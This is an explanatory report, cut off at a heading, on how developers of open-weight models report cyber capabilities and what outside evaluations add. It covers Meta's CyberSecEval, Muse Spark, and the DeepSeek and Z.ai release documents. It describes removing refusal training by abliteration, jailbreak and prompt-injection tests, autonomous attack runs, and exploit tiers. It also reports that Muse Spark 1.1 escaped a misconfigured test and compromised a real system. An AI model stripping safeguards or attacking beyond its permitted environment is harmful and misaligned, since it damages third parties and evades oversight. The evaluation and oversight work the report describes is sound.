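# How developers of open-weight AI models report cyber capabilities, and what outside tests add

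## What a cyber capability report contains and why it matters for open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, and people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. Developers of both kinds usually describe what a model can do in a release document, which may be a model card, technical report or launch post. For open-weight models, these documents have long included coding scores, which measure ordinary software work such as fixing reported bugs. They have much less often included results on cyber capability, which is how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. A model that can repair a program may also be able to attack one, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

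Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. DeepSeek makes the models of the same name, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Alibaba makes Qwen and MiniMax makes the M series. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, released the Llama models and was early to publish cyber tests. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed but have also released open-weight ones.

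Two government bodies do much of the outside testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, runs benchmarks on many developers' models. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of how much computation cyber tests need.

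### Why release is irreversible

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban accounts, tighten a filter when someone gets around it, or withdraw the model. AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private machines. The effects of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remain in the released weights, but anyone who has the weights can often remove them easily. One method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

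AISI lists benefits of openness as well as dangers. An organisation can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on a version that no provider will change or retire.

The main consequence for reporting is that evidence about an open-weight model can inform the release decision only if it exists before release, whereas the developer of a closed model can still restrict access if tests after launch find a dangerous skill. Later evidence about an open-weight model can still warn defenders, but they have little time, because the best open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed closed ones by only four to seven months in AISI's tests.

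### Capability, safeguards and risk

Release documents tend to mix three kinds of information. A cyber capability test measures whether a model can do security work, such as finding a flaw, moving through a network, or building an exploit (an input or program that lets an attacker use a flaw). A cyber safeguard test measures whether the model refuses harmful security requests, regardless of whether it could carry them out. A cyber risk assessment is a judgement, based on stated thresholds, about whether the model's cyber capability makes it unsafe to release.

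CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) treats capability and safeguards separately. CAISI measured the capability of the closed American models in its comparison using versions with their outer filters switched off, but tested safeguards on the versions available to the public. In one safeguard test, it gave each model 30 clearly malicious requests, first directly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) worked best on that model. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, makes a similar distinction by leaving refusal testing out of its guidance on automated evaluations.

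Assessing risk requires a decision about how much capability is too much, which no benchmark supplies. Developers usually begin with a threat model, which describes who might attack what and where AI would help them. Most companies' thresholds are variations on two, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The first is whether a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second is whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without a human. Meta's version of the second is the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. The Forum acknowledges that developers still have to judge what counts as "significant" help, and that nobody has settled how test scores translate into risk.

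Suppose a developer releases a model called Heron. Heron reproduces 80% of the known flaws in a benchmark, which puts it among the strongest open-weight models at security work. It also refuses 95 of 100 malicious requests, and a reader who sees only that figure will think it safe. In a simulated company network, it stalls a third of the way through the attack. The developer's threshold for unacceptable risk is a complete takeover without human help, which Heron does not achieve, so the developer concludes that the release is acceptable. A threshold based on how much the model helps novices might have led to the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If someone then downloads Heron and removes its refusal training, its refusal rate falls towards zero but its benchmark score hardly changes. The developer's conclusion holds only if the developer allowed for this from the start.

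Mixing the measurements can also make a model look weaker than it is. If a tester leaves the safeguards on and counts each refusal as a failure, a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, lists this among the known faults of model reports (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). The problem is worse for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards that lowered the score.

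### The coding benchmarks

In most of the tests below, the model works as an agent. Software called a scaffold or harness lets it run commands, read the results and try again.

SWE-bench Verified has been the standard coding benchmark in release documents. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes 500 tasks, each from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report's text and the unrepaired code, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests that decide the result. Some tests check that the bug is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works. The model solves the task only if it passes both sets, and the score is normally the share of tasks solved. Most of the tasks are small. The developers who screened them judged that 196 would take a person under fifteen minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Some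 evaluators don't run the full set. CAISI uses 489 tasks and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives 484, so a difference of a point or two between published scores means little.

A high score on SWE-bench Verified is now weaker evidence of coding ability than it was. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that each leading model it checked could recall the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. One remedy for memorised answers is a held-out test, whose tasks are not public. CAISI has built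 one for coding, called PortBench, in which the model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language.

Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, from configuring systems to training small models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes a task as having a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, automatic checks and a reference solution. The model gets the instruction and the environment, and succeeds if its work passes the checks. A few tasks concern security, but the overall score is the share of all attempts that pass, so it does not show security results separately.

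Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. Version 2.1 (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Version 3.0 introduced 74 harder tasks, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 33.8% on it, down from 83.8% on version 2.1. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and changed the time limits, and its maintainers want models retested on the whole benchmark.

### The cyber benchmarks

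The oldest format is the capture-the-flag task, or CTF, a security puzzle that human competitors also solve. The model gets access to a system with a deliberate weakness and succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves a hidden string, the flag. The score is the share of puzzles solved. CAISI's CTF-Archive, for example, contains 285 difficult puzzles from a platform at Arizona State University. CTFs are easy to grade and cover many skills, but unlike real software, they are designed to be solvable. Evaluators therefore also use cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model attempts a multi-step attack.

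*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests models on real software. Its 1,507 tasks are each based on a known vulnerability in one of 188 open-source projects. The vulnerabilities are errors in how programs handle memory, mostly in C and C++. In the main setting, the model gets a written description of the vulnerability, the unrepaired source code and a working copy of the program. It has to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability, and can try repeatedly. An attempt succeeds if the input crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one, which shows that the model triggered the right vulnerability.

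The CyberGym score is the share of flaws reproduced in this way. It does not measure whether a model can find flaws nobody has described to it, which Wang and colleagues test separately by withholding the description, or whether it can turn a crash into control of a computer. Developers sometimes blur this distinction. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, for example, presents its CyberGym result as a measure of "vulnerability discovery". Models also have less room left to improve on the benchmark. The best agents scored about 20% in 2025, while the eight models in Z.ai's August 2026 comparison all scored between 77% and 85%.

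*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a newer benchmark, covers what happens after the crash. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the heavily defended engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets more help than in CyberGym's main setting, because its materials include debugging tools and the patch that fixed the flaw, but it does not get an example input that triggers the flaw. Each run lasts at most 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool.

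In place of a single pass or fail, a grading program checks for 16 capability flags in five tiers:

| Tier | Flags | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Reach the faulty code |
| Triggering | 3 | Set off the flaw, for instance with a crash |
| Engine primitives | 4 | Read, write or forge objects inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage |
| General primitives | 5 | Get past the sandbox to leak addresses, or read and write elsewhere in the program's memory |
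| Control | 2 | Redirect the program, then run code of the attacker's choice |

CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures. If all 16 flags apply, a model that earns only the coverage and triggering flags scores 5/16, or 31%. A model that also earns every engine flag scores 9/16, or 56%, without ever escaping the sandbox. Lee and Brumley instead count the flaws on which a model reached each tier, which is more informative. They also pool the flags from three runs, so their results show the best a model managed, not how reliably it did so. A related benchmark, *ExploitGym* (2026), extends exploit building to ordinary programs and the Linux kernel.

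### What a useful report would state

Standards for reporting such results are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The most detailed checklist, by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests but expect it to be fairly simple to extend to cyber.

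A report should identify the exact model version, since developers and hosts often serve compressed copies. CAISI, for instance, states that it ran GLM-5.2 at reduced numerical precision, as Z.ai seems to do, and that it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its set-up. A report should also specify which safeguards were on during the test.

The next component is elicitation, which covers the prompts, tools, token budget and tuning that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Small changes in elicitation can have large effects. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders during a run, GPT-5.5 built engine primitives on 22 flaws, up from 13, while the count for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8.

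The token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during a task, matters at least as much. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its shorter cyber tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. If a model's success rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, its score is a lower bound on its ability. This is a particular problem when a developer wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because a small budget tends to make the model look less capable.

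Readers also need results for comparison models tested under the same conditions, and a measure of uncertainty. CAISI's standard error on CTF-Archive is about three percentage points, so a four-point gap between two models could easily be chance, which readers can't tell from the scores alone.

Finally, a report should compare the score with a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a capability of concern, and whether they set those values before running the test. A developer that chooses the threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above that score.

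## Meta's CyberSecEval: what four versions measured and what they said about Llama

Meta published the first version of CyberSecEval in December 2023 and has extended it three times since. It is the longest-running suite of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models, according to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of collections of malicious requests. Most of the tests are open source, so other developers can run them on their own models. Meta added tests of attack skill only after the first version. At least half the tests in every version instead measure how safe the code a model writes is, whether the model resists manipulation and refuses harmful requests, or how well it helps defenders.

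### Versions 1 and 2

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. It measured how often they suggested insecure code as coding assistants and how often they helped when asked to assist with an attack.

For the insecure-code test, Meta's researchers wrote 189 rules that detect 50 kinds of insecure practice in eight programming languages, and ran the rules over open-source projects to find real examples. They turned each example into a test in one of two forms. In the autocomplete form, the model has to continue the ten lines of code before the insecure passage. In the instruct form, it has to write code from a plain-language request, which another model wrote based on the passage. The same rules then check the output. On average, the models suggested insecure code in 30% of the tests. The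 rules missed about a fifth of the insecure code in a hand-labelled sample and raised few false alarms, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that models that were better at coding wrote insecure code more often. They suspected that stronger models learn more of the insecure practices in their training data. But part of the pattern may come from the scoring. The researchers measured code quality by how closely a model's output resembled the original code, which contained the insecure practice, so a model that reproduced the original would score well on quality and fail on security.

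Security engineers wrote sentence fragments for the attack requests. The researchers combined these and used a Llama model to add detail, producing 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. A separate judge model classified 53% of the replies as helpful to an attacker, averaged over all tested models and categories.

This is mainly a cyber safeguard test, although a model too weak to give a useful answer also passes. Some of the requests have legitimate uses. One asks for a script that scans a network for vulnerable services, which a company's security staff might well want. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Meta's documentation for version 4 describes a check on this, a false-refusal test that counts how often a model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous.

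Meta released version 2 in 2024. It added 251 hand-written cases of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model is processing, such as an email it has to summarise. It also added requests to abuse a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model run the code it writes. The model passes this second test if it refuses to attack the machine it is running on.

The other addition was the suite's first measure of attack skill, a set of small exploitation puzzles. The model has to find an input that breaks a short program, for instance by overflowing a block of memory or slipping a command into a database query. Meta generated the puzzles automatically so that models could not have seen the answers in training. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes them as toy programs that do not reflect the scale of real software. The scores also depended heavily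 on how the models were tested. The paper acknowledges that Google researchers got results up to 20 times better on the version 2 benchmark by giving models tools and letting them work in several steps.

### Version 3 and the Llama 3 models

Meta published CyberSecEval 3 on 23 July 2024, alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. It covers eight risks. Four are risks to third parties: phishing, help for human attackers, autonomous attacks, and software exploitation. Meta assessed each of these with a cyber capability test. The other four are risks to people who build applications on the model, and for these Meta reused the insecure-code, attack-request, prompt-injection and interpreter tests from earlier versions.

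In the phishing test, each model tried to persuade a simulated victim, played by another model, to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment. Wan and colleagues used versions of Llama 3 without refusal training. A judge model graded 250 conversations per model, and four people graded ten per model on a five-point scale. The human graders gave Llama 3 405B an average of 2.62, GPT-4 Turbo 2.90 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Simulated victims may not behave like real ones, so the scores are better evidence of how the models compare than of how many people each would fool.

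Llama 3 405B did best of the tested models on the exploitation puzzles, beating GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures). Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress. They gave each model a single prompt and no tools, although they knew Google had gotten much better results with tools.

### The human trial

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the model's help makes people better at cyberattacks, which bears directly on the common risk threshold of significant help to novices. Of the 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed the study. They included 31 "experts" with experience in offensive security, such as professional penetration testing, and 31 "novices" with technical backgrounds but no such experience.

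Each participant spent an hour attacking one machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking another with a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The model had no moderation. Participants used it through a chat window and copied text between the window and their terminal. Both machines came from Hack The Box, a hacking practice service whose users rate them among its easiest. Half of each group attacked the machines in one order and half in the other.

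The researchers divided each attack into four phases: finding the services running on the target, identifying a way in, gaining the ability to run commands, and taking full administrator control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using the terminal records.

| Outcome with the model, compared with search alone | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in phases completed | +22% (from 32 to 39) | −6% |
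| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference in completion rates | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Participants who felt they learned faster | 22 | 17 |

The time savings come only from people who reached the same phase in both hours. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that the model gave no statistically significant uplift, and that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

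The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was smaller than they wanted and that the study could detect only large effects. The novices completed 71 phases across the two hours. The researchers compared completion rates with a log-rank test. By a standard approximation for that test, 71 completions give an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model makes people complete phases about 1.9 times as fast. This estimate is rough because it treats the phases as independent, which they were not, but it suggests that the study would usually have missed an improvement of the size it observed.

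Everyone used the model in the second hour, so anything they learned in the first could have made the model look more helpful than it was. A larger sample would not have fixed this. Other problems could have made the model look less helpful. Some sessions overran, which may have put people under time pressure in the second hour, and one participant waited for long answers to finish because observers might want to see them. An outage also forced seven experts to do the second stage on a later day.

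Wan and colleagues list further limits: all participants worked for Meta and knew researchers were watching, and results might differ on harder machines. The trial is good evidence that Llama 3 405B could not turn a technically competent novice into a successful attacker within an hour, but weak evidence about smaller gains or what people could do with a week of practice.

### The autonomous attack runs

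Wan and colleagues tested whether models could carry out an attack without human help. They gave each model control of a Linux machine with hacking tools and told it to attack a Windows server on an isolated network. In each of 100 rounds, the model issued a command and read the result. Its instructions included five leaked username and password pairs, one of which belonged to a real account on the server. Another account had a weak password, "Password123!".

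The study consisted of 85 runs: 23 with Llama 3 405B, 20 with Llama 3.1 70B, 22 with GPT-4 Turbo and 20 with Alibaba's Qwen2 72B. The appendix shows that only 43 were Llama runs, but the main text treats all 85 as if they were. Judge models compared the transcripts with a list of 37 steps drawn from real ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment.

The models scanned the network and identified services competently. Llama 3 70B completed more than half of the least sophisticated steps. Every model completed at least one medium-risk step in some run, and Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 Turbo completed several. No model completed a high-risk step, and attempts to run exploits failed entirely. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks with Llama 3 low.

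The failures were consistent enough to support that judgement for an attacker who downloads the model and uses it much as Meta did. They are weaker evidence about an attacker who works to improve its performance. Meta's agent had no planning prompts, fine-tuning or extra tools for looking up information, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled user might get better results by adding them. The target was also a single Windows server, so the results don't show how the models would perform against Linux, cloud systems or a larger network.

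Llama 3 scored close to its competitors on tests of application risks. Llama 3 405B suggested insecure code in 31% of autocomplete tests and 39% of instruct tests, compared with 30% and 35% for GPT-4 Turbo. Prompt injection succeeded against Llama 3 405B 22% of the time, and the model complied with about 1% of requests to abuse a code interpreter.

Meta also tested Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and replies. It roughly halved the Llama 3 models' compliance with attack requests, but also blocked 10% of borderline but harmless requests. Wan and colleagues recommend it to companies that host Llama for others. An attacker who runs a private copy can leave it out, so these results have little bearing on the risk of releasing the weights.

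### Version 4 and the turn to defence

Version 4, released in 2025, added tests of defensive work. One of them, AutoPatchBench, gives the model crashes found by a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. The model has to write a patch that removes the underlying flaw. The skill is partly dual-use, since anyone who wants to exploit a crash must also work out what caused it, but the benchmark scores only the repair.

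Meta built the other addition, CyberSOCEval, with the security company CrowdStrike. "SOC" stands for security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran samples of real malware in a sealed environment and logged what the malware did. They used a Llama model to write 609 multiple-choice questions about the logs, and security experts checked and edited the questions. A question can have as many as ten correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and nothing else. The models they tested answered between 15% and 28% of the questions correctly.

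A second set of 588 questions covers threat intelligence reports, which describe attackers and their methods. Models that read the reports as page images answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly and scored 5 to 10 percentage points higher when they got the text instead.

Larger and newer models generally did better. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not get the boost they get in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues took this as a sign that developers had not trained them to reason about security analysis. The result also suggests that progress on coding benchmarks does not automatically carry over to defensive security work.

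The table below sorts the tests in each version by what they mainly measure. It counts the two parts of CyberSOCEval separately and omits the human trial from version 4 because Meta's documentation for that version lists only automated tests.

| Version | Attack skill | Refusal of harmful requests | Safe code and resistance to injection | Defensive skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
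| 2 (2024) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (2024) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 (2025) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Tests of attack skill therefore made up half of version 3 and less than a third of version 4. Even these proportions overstate how much the suite measures danger, because the exploitation puzzles are tiny and the phishing victims are simulated. A developer could truthfully report that it had run CyberSecEval after running only the insecure-code tests, which don't measure whether a model can break into a system.

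### Llama's coding scores beside its cyber results

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives the 405B model 89.0% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 short Python functions. Meta published cyber results at the same time, including the failed exploits and the inconclusive human trial. Readers could not have guessed either from the coding score alone. HumanEval tests whether a model can write a few correct lines from a clear description, whereas an autonomous attack requires it to explore an unfamiliar system and recover from mistakes.

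The model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, gives scores for coding but not for cyber capabilities. It reports that Maverick, the larger of the two models Meta released, scored 43.4% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems. Llama 3.1 405B scored 27.7%. The card also describes tests of whether Llama 4 could automate attacks and find and exploit vulnerabilities, but it gives only Meta's conclusion that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic outcome. Without the scores, readers can't tell whether Llama's attack skill improved along with its coding.

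Meta kept measuring, and its documentation says it applied CyberSecEval 4 to Llama 4 and to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But scores on patching flaws or analysing malware would not fill the model card's gap on attack capabilities.

### Did Meta publish dangerous-capability results?

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (July 2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI criticised Meta for generally not reporting quantitative estimates of Llama's dangerous capabilities. FAR.AI is a nonprofit research group that also ran its own tests on Llama. The researchers gave the example of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, where Meta reported having done evaluations but published neither methods nor results. As far as they knew, Meta had done these evaluations without trying to remove the model's safeguards.

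The criticism is wrong about Meta's cyber work on Llama 3. CyberSecEval 3 reports figures for phishing, exploitation, human uplift and autonomous attacks, and describes the conditions of each test. Meta also removed the obstacle that worried Dombrowski and colleagues by using models without refusal training for phishing and unmoderated models for the human trial and the autonomous runs. The criticism fits Llama 4 much better, because its model card gives a conclusion about catastrophic cyber risk without supporting figures.

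Meta's first risk framework, the Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, defined catastrophic outcomes that Meta wanted to prevent. These included the automated takeover of a company network and the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, criticized the framework for giving no details on risk assessment. Meta described the framework as a first iteration and expected to update it.

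CyberSecEval 3 reported scores and the framework set thresholds, but neither specified which scores would meet a threshold. Llama 4's card gave only a conclusion about the thresholds, and readers had no published results to check it against.

### Muse Spark

In April 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark, its next major model after Llama, to power its Meta AI assistant. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its AI systems. Unlike with Llama, Meta did not release the weights. It also replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI, and applies to open, API and closed releases. Meta promised reports on its evaluation results, its reasons for deployment and the limits of its tests.

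Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, gives far more cyber detail than anything Meta published with Llama 4. On Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, Muse Spark solved 65.4% on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 72% of 198 other puzzles that Meta had collected or written. On CyberGym, it reproduced 43.5% of the known flaws, about the same as Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 (41.3%) and well behind Claude Opus 4.6 (66.6%).

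Meta ran Muse Spark in a simple agent with a command line and Python, for up to 24 hours per task, and let it submit as many as 100 flags. Limiting it to one submission lowered the Cybench score by 5.6 percentage points. To check that the agent was not lowering Muse Spark's scores, Meta ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the same agent on CyberGym. Opus scored 72.2%, slightly higher than Anthropic had reported. Most of Muse Spark's solutions to the puzzles came early, but it kept solving harder ones as its token budget grew, so its scores are probably a lower bound.

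Irregular supplied the results most relevant to Meta's risk thresholds. Meta had engaged Irregular, but the tests were private and used Irregular's own agent, so they were held-out and partly independent. They included 27 "atomic" challenges, each testing one kind of attack skill, and ten scenarios that required a complete attack across several machines. Irregular ran each one 20 times. Muse Spark solved 19 of the 27 atomic challenges at least once and none of the ten scenarios. It often got into a first machine with a well-known technique, but it consistently failed to move on to others.

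Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes, as Meta does, that the model did not materially change the threat landscape. The two accounts differ on how well it handled difficult tasks. Irregular reports that Muse Spark solved four of the six atomic challenges it rated hard or expert. Meta reports that the model solved only one of 12 hard challenges across atomic tasks and scenarios. The companies must have used different difficulty labels.

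Meta reused only CyberSecEval's insecure-code tests for Muse Spark. On these, 62.0% of the model's autocomplete answers and 69.5% of its instruct answers contained no known insecure pattern. Meta replaced the old phishing test with 852 longer scam conversations from the company Charlemagne Labs. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100 on the new test, slightly ahead of four open-weight models. It complied with 68.8% of the scam requests on its own, but with less than 0.5% inside Meta AI, which adds filters around the model.

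Meta rated the cyber risk "moderate or lower" based on capability alone, without counting refusals. This is a full cyber risk assessment, with named threat scenarios and relevant results. However, in the cyber section Meta does not give a score that would have changed the rating. It refers to a substantial gap between the model's abilities and the thresholds, and readers have to trust its judgement about how much smaller the gap would have to be for the rating to change.

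That judgement soon changed. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, gives these scores for single attempts:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| Meta's own puzzle collection | 72.0% | 89.9% | – | – |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| ExploitGym | – | 0.8% | 14.8% | – |
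| Irregular's attack scenarios | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |

Meta could no longer rule out that the model, without added protections, reached the "high" risk threshold for cybersecurity. It still released the model because it judged that refusals, measures against persistent misuse and monitoring of long-term usage brought the remaining risk back down. The score on the attack scenarios barely changed, so it cannot explain the new rating. Meta appears to have given weight to the large gains on narrower tasks, which is reasonable if a human attacker can supply the planning that the model lacks.

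In August, Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a capture-the-flag evaluation and compromised a real organisation's system, according to a letter to Mark Zuckerberg from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* records that Meta was running the evaluation with Irregular and that someone had misconfigured the test environment. One successful attack does not give a success rate, but it shows that a model scoring 0.5% on elaborate scenarios could still break into a weak real system.

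### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a good home computer. Meta trained it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark (a method called distillation). Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes its permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, gives coding scores of 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

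The card has no cyber capability score. It rates cyber risk as "Moderate or lower risk (inferred)" because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. Meta did run Muse Glimmer on six benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and the card shows the results beside those of other open-weight models. It refers readers to a fuller report for more detail on the evaluations.

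The inference is better than no assessment. Meta had based Muse Spark 1.0's rating on the model's capability alone, so the rating does not depend on filters that Muse Glimmer's users would lack. But the inference assumes that a model with weaker general ability is also weaker at cyber work, which is what a test would check. The rating was also given to a model whose weights Meta had not released. People can fine-tune Muse Glimmer for security work, and Meta's tests of Muse Spark 1.0 did not include such fine-tuning.

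On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta derived the model from Muse Spark 1.2 and gave it further safety training for use outside Meta's own services. Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports that the model met release criteria Meta drew from a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

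Meta had relied on refusals and monitoring to bring Muse Spark 1.1 below its threshold, and it cannot count on either once people can download the weights. If version 1.2 is at least as good at cyber work as version 1.1, Meta needs another justification for releasing its weights. It could show that the model stays below the threshold after someone has removed its safety training, or explain why it now accepts more capability than it did in July. An outsider cannot tell from a pass against the new criteria which of these Meta did. To check the decision, they would need cyber scores for the released weights with the refusals removed, and the level of capability at which Meta would have held the model back.

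## Release documents that give coding scores and no cyber results

Meta's cyber reporting was uneven, but some of its main competitors published far less. DeepSeek reported strong coding results but no cyber capability score with R1 in January 2025 and with the preview of V4 in April 2026. Z.ai did the same with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Both companies began publishing cyber scores alongside coding scores in August 2026.

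| Model and release date | Headline coding results | Cyber capability test | Cyber safeguard test | Cyber risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | SWE-bench Verified 49.2%, LiveCodeBench 65.9%, Codeforces rating 2029 | None listed | None listed at release; a later version has cybercrime questions inside a broader category | None listed at release; a later version has a general ethics statement |
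| DeepSeek-V4-Pro preview, April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified 80.6%, SWE-bench Pro 55.4%, Terminal-Bench 2.0 67.9%, Codeforces rating 3206 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash preview, April 2026 | SWE-bench Verified 79.0%, SWE-bench Pro 52.6%, Terminal-Bench 2.0 56.9%, Codeforces rating 3052 | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Z.ai called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks | None, according to CAISI | None, according to CAISI | Outside CAISI's statement |

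Codeforces is a programming-contest website that rates competitors on a scale similar to chess ratings. "None listed" means the developer published no cyber results. DeepSeek or Z.ai may have run cyber tests privately, but people deciding whether to worry about a model could not use the results.

The release documents for Moonshot's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's models would need the same check, because these two developers' documents are not evidence about those models.

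### R1 at its release

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model it had released a month earlier. The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program rewarded correct final answers.

The method worked best on contest problems. R1 scored 65.9% on LiveCodeBench, up from 36.2% for V3, and its Codeforces rating put it ahead of 96.3% of human competitors. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller, from 42.0% to 49.2%, about level with OpenAI's o1 (48.9%) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.8%). DeepSeek explained that it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run.

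DeepSeek reported that it capped each answer in these tests at 32,768 tokens, generally sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question, and averaged the results. To stop R1 from memorising answers, it removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution. It acknowledged that this filter misses paraphrases, so older benchmarks may still have leaked into the training data.

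Readers can learn little about cyber skill from any of this. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, so the model would probably have done badly as an autonomous attacker. But a person could have run commands for it, as the participants in Meta's human trial did with Llama 3, and DeepSeek published no test of that kind either.

### What DeepSeek added for Nature

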